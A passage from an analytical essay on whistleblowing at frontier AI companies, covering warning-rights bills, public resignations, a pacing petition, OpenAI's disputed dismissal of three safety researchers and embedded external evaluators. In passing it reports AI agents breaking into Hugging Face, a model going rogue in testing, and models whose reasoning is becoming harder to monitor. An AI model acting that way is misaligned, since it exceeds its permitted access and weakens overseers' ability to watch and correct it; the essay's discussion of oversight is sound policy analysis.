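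Wider protection would also make it harder to dismiss people for good reasons. Suppose a company dismisses an employee for leaking documents after the employee reported a danger. Under SB 53, if the report played any part in the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Showing that this is somewhat more likely than not would not be enough. An employee who expects to be dismissed would have a reason to file a safety report first. But under an ordinary standard of proof, companies could more easily get away with retaliation by finding another reason for the dismissal, which is rarely difficult. Nuclear and airline companies have operated under rules similar to SB 53's for decades.

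The federal bill should give more attention to the risk of exposing secrets. Anyone who reads a precise warning about weak security also learns how to exploit the weakness. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other officials. Grassley's bill would let an employee send the same information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and has no rules for how their offices should handle it. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem, and their staff take urgent concerns to an inspector general, who assesses them before they go to the congressional intelligence committees. A designated office for AI warnings could do the same, though it would add another step where a warning could get lost.

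The bill also leaves unclear whether employees may reveal trade secrets. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information, while a 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may fall outside that immunity, and the company could argue that the report was therefore unlawful and unprotected. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers. Otherwise, employees who warn of lawful dangers, whom the bill would help most, would face the greatest legal risk in giving officials the details they need.

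## Warnings made to the public

The best-known public warnings from AI companies have come from people who were resigning. California's and New York's laws protect reports to officials but not posts on social media, so an employee who wants to warn the public has good reason to resign first. Confidentiality agreements still apply after an employee resigns, which limits what the warning can contain.

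Suppose the tester whose model completed 4 of 20 attacks resigns over the release. The tester can write that the company releases models before it understands them, but cannot describe the test or its result. Readers can confirm that the tester worked there but can't check the judgment, so they have to decide how far to trust it based on the tester's job, what the tester stood to gain or lose, and whether others in a position to know agree.

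### Resignations before September 2026

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike was well placed to judge whether the company took the work seriously, but he didn't identify a model or a decision that outsiders could investigate.

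Mrinank Sharma gave the public even less detail when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril".

Researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same month, after two years there. The American radio station KFGO reported that she explained her "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT in a New York Times essay. She thought the plans created "a potential for manipulating users". Confidentiality mattered less in her case because OpenAI's advertising was public. Readers could judge her argument for themselves, and her inside knowledge mainly gave them a reason to listen.

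### Jacob Coxon's posts

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that accounts of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so it had to get there first. He accused executives of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He said a solution might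 require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and he did not think a private company should make that decision alone.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. At work he would have seen how fast models were improving and how colleagues talked about it, but he did not work on safety and does not seem to have cited any test results. Most of what he wrote was forecast or opinion, but his claim about executives' private fears was a factual one that his colleagues could confirm or deny.

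Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that staff really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other Anthropic safety researchers, also backed Coxon, and that Benton called his account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

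Hubinger's reply was more informative than the posts that prompted it because it said the company lacked a plan, a fact about its work that he is the person who should know. His 10% is a personal guess. He was still working at the company when he replied.

Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". According to paddo, its chief executive then said on CNN on 13 September that he mostly agreed with Coxon. Coxon gave several interviews but does not appear to have testified to Congress.

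### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his departure in an essay in The Atlantic in early October. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on the website Drudge Retort, quotes a news report on the essay. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the consequences of each error were growing. His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought the company was hurrying from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning.

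The failure Robinson cited was already public, so his essay added an explanation but no new facts. It also proposed a remedy that readers could evaluate. Forlini (2026) had complained in Fortune that Coxon's posts left people anxious and unsure what to do, while Robinson at least pointed to an industry whose methods regulators could study.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a petition to the US government. Stan (2026) reported that number in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it passed 1,200 the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

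*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement's only request was for the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make it possible to slow down later, and the statement did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Leike (by then at Anthropic) and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI.

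Anthropic endorsed the petition. OpenAI said the world might eventually have to control the pace of AI and that it wanted to help develop ways to do so, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger.

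The petition was not really a warning that bypassed management at Anthropic and OpenAI, because management there supported it. An employee who signs alongside the chief executive risks little and may even help their career. By contrast, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the right to warn letter in 2024 did so anonymously. Signing the petition took more independence at Meta. The petition is good evidence that many insiders accept the general diagnosis, but its organisers did not publish a total for each company or how many people declined to sign, so a thousand signatures could come from most of one company's researchers or from a small minority at several.

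### How much the warnings prove

A large company will occasionally have a researcher resign with a public warning even if it is careful. Suppose it has 2,000 researchers, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing this if the company is careful and a 0.3% chance if it is reckless. At least one would do so in 86% of years at the careful company and in nearly every year at the reckless one, so a single such resignation barely helps an outsider tell them apart. Six or more in a year would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen in about 2% of years at the careful company and 55% at the reckless one.

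These invented figures support paying attention to repeated warnings, but that support depends on people deciding independently. One resignation can encourage the next, and several people may be reacting to the same incident. Repetition is most useful when each speaker saw something different. Leike could judge how OpenAI treated his team, and Robinson could judge how it handled transparency. A fifth general statement that AI might kill everyone adds much less, regardless of who makes it.

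The decision to leave is also a poor measure of how worried someone is. Hubinger and Coxon both took extinction seriously, but Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best and stayed, while Coxon concluded that the race itself was the problem and left. They disagreed about whether working there made things better. People who think the danger is exaggerated may have left long ago, never joined, or seen no point in arguing with colleagues in public. Three Anthropic researchers backed Coxon within days, but they are not a representative sample of the company's staff.

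Motives need checking too. Leike went to a competitor, which could have made him harsher about OpenAI, although someone who thought a competitor was safer would also want to work there. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, and his remaining equity was in OpenAI, so criticising the company went against his financial interest. Sceptics also suspect AI companies of advertising their products' power by calling them dangerous, and Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, which shows that he planned the announcement but doesn't affect whether it was true.

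Executives who issue warnings have larger interests at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown could protect that lead, though it could also be the right policy. The best protection against the conflict of interest is for someone other than Anthropic to set the terms.

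Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's, which suggests that repeated warnings had not dulled the public's interest. Lichtenberg suggests that timing helped, because in early 2026 public opinion had turned against building AI data centres. He also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

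### What changed afterwards

| Warning | Later decisions | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved his team; its board set up a safety committee the same month | Fairly strong for the team, weak for the committee |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | No known change to the advertising | None |
| Petition, July 2026 | White House accord calling for outside evaluators; steps towards an incident hotline with China | Possible, but other causes are at least as likely |
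| Coxon, September 2026 | Promises of outside evaluators; a Senate bill | Weak for the content, stronger for the timing |
| Robinson, October 2026 | None known | None |

Access for third-party evaluators is the most important change in the table. Four days after Coxon's first post, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of these evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Altman promised the same for OpenAI in a reply that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. This could help a great deal with filtering, because the evaluators would see some of the evidence without relying on a manager's summary.

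Coxon may have hastened the announcement or made it harder to back out of, but Amodei gave two other reasons for it: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned AI agents might do. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws had already asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, but in November Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By then Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

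The same essay describes the White House accord and the planned hotline, which come closer to what the petition's signatories wanted. But Altman himself had told White House officials that pacing was needed, and a government alarmed by the Hugging Face incident might have acted without the petition or the lobbying.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. He then joined Amy Klobuchar and John Thune in sponsoring a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that posed a catastrophic risk. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the bill to the post, and especially to Hubinger's confirmation of it. The post probably helped senators support the bill publicly, but the drafting had very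 likely begun earlier, because senators rarely agree on a bill's contents in four days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, which he was already working on before the post, according to paddo. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill.

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development in response to the Hugging Face incident, a much clearer effect than any of the resignations had. Public warnings may influence how people interpret an incident more than whether a company reacts to it.

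### Whether to leave loudly

The best argument for resigning in public is that it can prompt others to speak who would otherwise have kept quiet. Before Coxon's posts, an outsider who suspected that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence could not easily have got its head of alignment science to say so. A resignation also costs the speaker a salary and often equity, which makes the warning more believable than an anonymous complaint. Someone who has tried the reporting line and has no confidential evidence that a regulator could use may have no better option.

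But former employees can't see tests run after they leave, so Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic's models began to go out of date on the day he left. Resignations can also make a warning from inside less likely. If five people on a safety team each independently had a 30% chance of reporting a serious danger, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of them reported it. If the three most worried people resigned and the company did not replace them, that chance would fall to 51%, or lower if the remaining two were less inclined to speak up.

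OpenAI's history gives this argument some support. The company dissolved the Superalignment team after Leike and Sutskever left, and the AGI Readiness team after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. Management might have planned to dissolve the teams anyway, and the leaders might have left because they knew it. Either way, OpenAI lost some of the people best placed to notice and report a danger.

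How much is lost when an employee leaves depends on their job. Anthropic probably lost little safety information when Coxon left, because he worked on pretraining and had been there for a few months at most. Robinson's job was to help outsiders understand OpenAI's safety work, so the public may have lost more from his departure than it gained from his essay.

Staying is also risky, as OpenAI's employees had reason to consider when the company dismissed members of its safety team that autumn. But Coxon needed colleagues who stayed. If Hubinger had resigned with him, the public would have heard from two unhappy former employees, and Anthropic could have replied that its current head of alignment science disagreed.

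## The OpenAI safety researchers dismissed in October 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working closely with third-party evaluators it had let in. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Working with such evaluators lets employees discuss a danger with outsiders who can see evidence the public can't, and it looks safer than resigning in public. But when an employee's job includes talking to outsiders, the employee and the company can disagree about whether a message was safety work or a leak.

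### Evaluators as a side channel

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company opened its records for six days to two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. METR published a detailed report in late August.

An evaluator can avoid some filtering by reading the records itself. It can also ask staff about things the records leave out, and answering a question is easier for them than accusing a manager. The tester whose model completed 4 of 20 attacks, for example, could tell METR that there was no time to try stronger tools.

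Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for bringing evaluators in early. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face break-in happened at a much earlier stage of development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo does this kind of evaluation and benefits from wider access, but its point about timing still holds.

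The company still decides which evaluators to admit, what they see and which employees they meet, so an employee's message to METR can be part of the job or a breach of confidentiality, depending on what the company has authorised.

### From the September promise to the dismissals

On 12 September Sam Altman followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for evaluators' work, including time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four commitments, including one to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

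The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by three people who support whistleblowers, says they came two days after the accord. It argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Nobody has shown that the dismissals were as contradictory as this suggests. Altman had promised that the company would grant access, which does not entitle each employee to decide what to pass on. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and that he would demand an explanation.

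The three researchers posted a letter about their dismissals on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

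### Three disputed dismissals

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds that the company was still working out its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

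OpenAI has not publicly identified a message that broke a rule. Forlini reported that the company did not connect the dismissals with METR when it spoke to Fortune. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reported OpenAI's claim that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once.

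Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, described a case unrelated to evaluators. She said the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox without any sign of whom they were for. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access. OpenAI has not publicly responded to these details.

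Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition for a way to slow AI development made famous. OpenAI is unlikely to have dismissed her for supporting pacing, because 394 of its employees signed the petition and Altman supported it. She could still have annoyed her managers in some way that outsiders don't know about.

Balesni helped found the evaluator Apollo Research in 2023 before joining OpenAI. He worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had discussed the agreement with directors and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed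 sensitive details before sharing documents. He invited OpenAI to put any specific concern in writing.

The researchers also denied leaking the information behind a 1 September article in The Information about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to limit such techniques across the industry. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

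No public document shows what the three researchers sent to outsiders, which rule forbade it or whether a manager had approved it. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and the researchers have not published their messages, which their confidentiality agreements may prevent. METR, which depends on OpenAI's cooperation, should have the other half of Korbak's correspondence, but it declined to comment to NPR. The researchers' accounts are specific enough for OpenAI to contradict them easily if they are false. This counts only slightly in the researchers' favour, because companies often refuse to discuss individual employees, even when they have a good case.

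### The letter to the oversight bodies

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, whose members they described as responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They also posted it publicly on X on 8 October. The company had evidently received it earlier, because an unnamed research leader replied to its recommendations in an internal memo on 7 October. The leader assured staff that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Nobody has said publicly what the directors did with the letter.

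The researchers first asked OpenAI to keep its promise of employee-like access for evaluators. They feared the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow the evaluators' role.

They also asked OpenAI to preserve "monitorability", meaning staff's ability to read a model's reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, but some new designs make it harder to monitor. The researchers wrote that monitorability was already declining, and that companies relying on it for safety should not pursue developments that reduce it further.

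Finally, they wanted the company to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns internally and externally, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. Agreeing to the first two was easy because Altman had already made the promise on access, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Koch points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after that statement, although the company's own paper describes the model as harder to monitor. The request for clear rules on outside contacts is a better test of OpenAI's sincerity, because anyone can check whether the company has published them.

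### How courts tell retaliation from discipline

Employers seldom admit to retaliation, and an employee who has raised a valid concern may also have broken a rule. American courts therefore rely mostly on indirect evidence.

One requirement is that whoever made the decision knew about the warning. OpenAI's managers knew that Korbak talked to METR, since this was his job. But contact with an evaluator is not a warning, and none of the three has publicly described reporting a specific danger before being dismissed. Balesni comes closest, because he discussed his work on monitorability with directors and executives. His case would be stronger if he had told them that a particular model was unsafe, and the same people had then helped decide to dismiss him.

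Courts also look at timing. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court said that an employee who relies on timing alone must show that the complaint and the punishment were "very close" in time, and that an employer may go ahead with a step it was already considering when the complaint arrived. OpenAI dismissed the researchers about a month after both METR's report and The Information's article, so the timing does little to show whether managers resented the report or OpenAI was investigating a leak. The two days between the accord and the dismissals are even weaker evidence, because a thorough investigation would almost certainly have begun before the accord.

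How an employer treats comparable staff is often better evidence. In *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999), a federal appeals court listed three things to weigh when a government whistleblower loses a job: the strength of the employer's evidence, its motive to retaliate, and how it treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers. At OpenAI, the useful comparison would be with people who broke the same information rules but had no dispute with management.

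Suppose 12 employees had broken those rules equally seriously over two years, and OpenAI dismissed five of them, including all three who had been outspoken about safety. If being outspoken made no difference, the chance of all three being among the five would be about 1 in 22. A judge would find that suspicious. But the comparison depends on the breaches being equally serious, and OpenAI says the three researchers broke its policies repeatedly. A court could order the company to produce its disciplinary records, but without a court case the public has no way to see them.

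The burden of proof can then decide a close case. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 65% chance that OpenAI would have dismissed an employee for the rule-breaking alone. OpenAI would win under the ordinary standard, which favors the more likely account, but would probably lose under the "clear and convincing" standard of California's whistleblower law. An employee also does not always have to prove hostility. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who report fraud under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not show that the employer meant to retaliate.

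The researchers may not benefit from any of this, because the easier standard applies only to warnings that the law protects. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, wrote that he knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety group, and he doubted that one should. Such a law would need to distinguish METR from any other organisation that wanted a competitor's secrets. Nolan reported that Bullock had no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because he did not know what they had shared or with whom.

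In the same week as the dismissals, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. An employee who took evidence of an illegal practice to that office would have had much better legal protection than one who gave it to METR, even though METR's staff would probably have understood the evidence sooner.

### Comparison with Ryan Beiermeister

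Motive is also disputed in the case of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed erotic content in ChatGPT before OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 for alleged discrimination. Because she objected to a specific product, and colleagues could probably testify about who knew of her objection, a court could consider her warning separately from the alleged misconduct. By contrast, the misconduct alleged against Korbak and Balesni consists partly of their safety work.

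| Person | Ground for dismissal | Did the alleged misconduct involve safety work? | Most useful missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communication with METR, by his account | Yes | His messages to METR and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email, by her account | No | Her requests to IT and the log of what she opened |
| Balesni | Too much contact with outside safety groups, by his account | Yes | The documents he shared and any approval from his managers |
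| Beiermeister | Discrimination against a male employee, according to OpenAI | No | The complaint and how OpenAI handled similar ones |

If Wang's account is accurate and complete, Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain as an ordinary one, because few companies would dismiss someone for opening one misdirected email and reporting it immediately. OpenAI's claim of repeated violations would explain the decision, but the company has not said what the other violations were. The cases of Korbak and Balesni are harder to judge from outside. A researcher acting in good faith can still reveal too much, and a company may have good reason to dismiss someone who does, because competitors or foreign governments could use its secrets.

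### Why unclear rules silence colleagues

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, the researchers' colleagues could conclude that talking to evaluators could get them dismissed too. They know that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, that two of them had frequent contact with outside groups, and that the company has described the offence only in general terms. The dismissed researchers wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Colleagues who don't know which act led to the dismissals have to avoid any that might have.

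Uncertainty about the rules most affects the employees who talk to evaluators most often. Suppose an employee thinks each conversation carries a 2% chance of unknowingly breaking a rule. Someone who has one conversation a year may accept that risk, but someone who has 50 has a 64% chance of breaking a rule at least once. The obvious way to reduce the risk is to talk less, so the evaluator loses its best-informed contacts first. Clear rules would let the same employee have all 50 conversations and avoid only the forbidden subjects.

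OpenAI called its policies "clear", while the researchers wrote that the company was making policy during the investigation. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information and still improvise exceptions when evaluators arrive in a crisis. An employee working under those exceptions may not know when they end. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner defended himself similarly in 2024, saying that his outside conversations were normal at OpenAI. Two such disputes in three years suggest that everyday practice at OpenAI had come to differ somewhat from its written rules.

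In its January 2026 policy on raising concerns, OpenAI promised to protect staff from retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and told them to use the channels it listed, which do not include outside evaluators. An employee who told METR about a danger could still not be sure that the company would treat the conversation as part of their work.

OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for saying so little about the dismissals, including the researchers' privacy, a possible lawsuit and the sensitivity of the information. It could still explain the rules to everyone else by publishing examples of what an employee may tell an evaluator, naming someone who can quickly approve doubtful cases, and promising not to punish anyone for following that person's advice. Giving a written reason for each dismissal, at least to the person dismissed, would also make false rumours easier to correct.

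### What evaluators could hear by November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The researchers' fear that the company would drop METR had not come true. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than oversight.

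The access was narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to interview employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

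The dismissals may not have caused the restrictions. OpenAI had published cautious principles for assessors on 22 September, before it dismissed anyone, and a first trial with four organisations would probably have had limits anyway. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for much less. By contrast, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does.

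Apollo's agreement shows most clearly how a warning could pass through an evaluator. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may talk to employees the company has approved in advance. They can ask to add people to the approved list, but if anyone not on it contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo Research cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

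These rules are clearer than the ones the three researchers described, and they are an improvement for approved employees. If the tester who saw 4 successful attacks in 20 were on the approved list, Apollo could hear about the result, ask for the test records and publish a finding based on them without quoting the tester. A tester who was not on the list would have to tell OpenAI about the conversation before it had properly begun. An employee who wanted to reach an evaluator after failing to persuade management would therefore be better off using the Integrity Line or going to the attorney general.

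## Whether warning rights push companies to restrict information

Employees can warn only about dangers they know of, so a right to warn could backfire if executives responded by telling fewer people about their riskiest projects.

### Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, made this argument in June 2024 in an online thread addressed to the signatories of the right to warn letter. Mowshowitz reproduces much of the thread. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but he objected to the letter's fourth principle, which would protect staff who publish confidential information as a last resort. He thought the principle gave safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement".

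He thought that releasing a frontier company's confidential information could be dangerous in itself, even with good motives. He also thought the policy would destroy an informal bargain in which company leaders let staff worry about AI in public as long as they kept the company's secrets. He wrote "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings" if you announce that you might wreck their launch.

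Suppose a product manager is deciding whether to invite a safety researcher to the first meeting about a launch. The manager doesn't know whether this researcher would ever publish a secret, or what the researcher would count as a failed process, because the signatories did not define one. The researcher's advice might improve the product, but a leak could ruin the launch, and the manager would get the blame. The manager risks nothing by leaving the researcher out, and the researcher may never learn that the meeting took place. Because the manager can't tell which researchers would publish a secret, those who never would are left out too. Hotlines and statutes don't help then, because nobody outside the project knows enough to write a warning.

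Other parts of Achiam's case are weaker. He said staff had always been free to discuss the risks of advanced AI in public, with confidentiality as the only limit. But until twelve days before the letter, OpenAI's standard exit agreement had forbidden even true criticism of the company. He proposed instead a narrower right to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material, which is close to the letter's third principle. Under that rule, the tester in the earlier example still could not tell anyone outside the company that the model had completed 4 of 20 attacks.

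Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues there had sought her out for launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns. They knew she might delay the launch and trusted her to be reasonable. She is one person at one company, and her colleagues were trusting her to object in the meeting, which is much easier to accept than publishing what she heard there. But her experience suggests that product staff can tolerate a safety researcher who might stop a launch, provided the researcher keeps their information confidential.

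William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two of the signatories, said they wanted companies to create a reporting process that staff would actually use. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI would build one unless it faced consequences for failing to. He still concluded that the fourth principle would probably do more harm than good.

### How many people should know

Suppose 400 people know the secrets of a new model, and each has a 0.5% chance of publishing one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^400, or about 87%. If only 40 people know, the chance falls to 18%, so executives who worry about secrets have a strong reason to shrink the group.

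But the same people watch for danger. If each has a 2% chance of spotting a particular hazard and reporting it inside the company, 400 people will almost certainly produce at least one report, while 40 people will do so only 55% of the time. The percentages are only illustrations, but any company that shrinks the group accepts a lower chance of learning about hazards.

The independence assumption matters a great deal here. The 0.5% and 2% figures are consistent if a quarter of those who report the hazard find that the company's process has failed, and then go public. Treating these failures as independent means that the company might ignore one person's report and act on a colleague's report of the same hazard, but executives would usually treat both reports alike. An alternative assumption is that the process fails for everybody a quarter of the time and otherwise works for everybody.

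| | 400 people know | 40 people know |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports the hazard internally | Nearly 100% | 55% |
| Somebody publishes a secret, if the process fails for each person separately | 86% | 18% |
| Somebody publishes a secret, if the process fails for everybody or for nobody | 25% | 14% |

Under the more realistic assumption, shrinking the group lowers the chance of a disclosure by 11 percentage points instead of 68, but it still lowers the chance of an internal report by about 45 points. The figure of nearly 100% is also too high, because people who work together can all get used to the same danger, as Thiokol's engineers and managers did for years. If that happens, a group of 400 is not much more likely to report the danger than a group of 40.

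The formula also applies the same probabilities to everyone. Suppose 20 of the 400 work on safety and each has a 10% chance of spotting and reporting the hazard, against 1% for everybody else. The chance of a report is then 90% if a group of 40 includes all the safety staff and 33% if it includes none of them. If safety staff are also more likely to publish, at 2% each against 0.5%, leaving them out cuts the chance of a disclosure from 40% to 18%. A manager who cares mainly about secrecy would leave them out, as Achiam predicted, and the company would be much less likely to hear about the hazard.

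Some hazards are visible only to someone who knows what two teams are doing. A tester may know that a model can carry out an attack when it has better tools, while a product team may know that customers will get those tools next month. If they aren't allowed to discuss their projects with each other, neither will know there is a hazard to warn about.

### What OpenAI closed off

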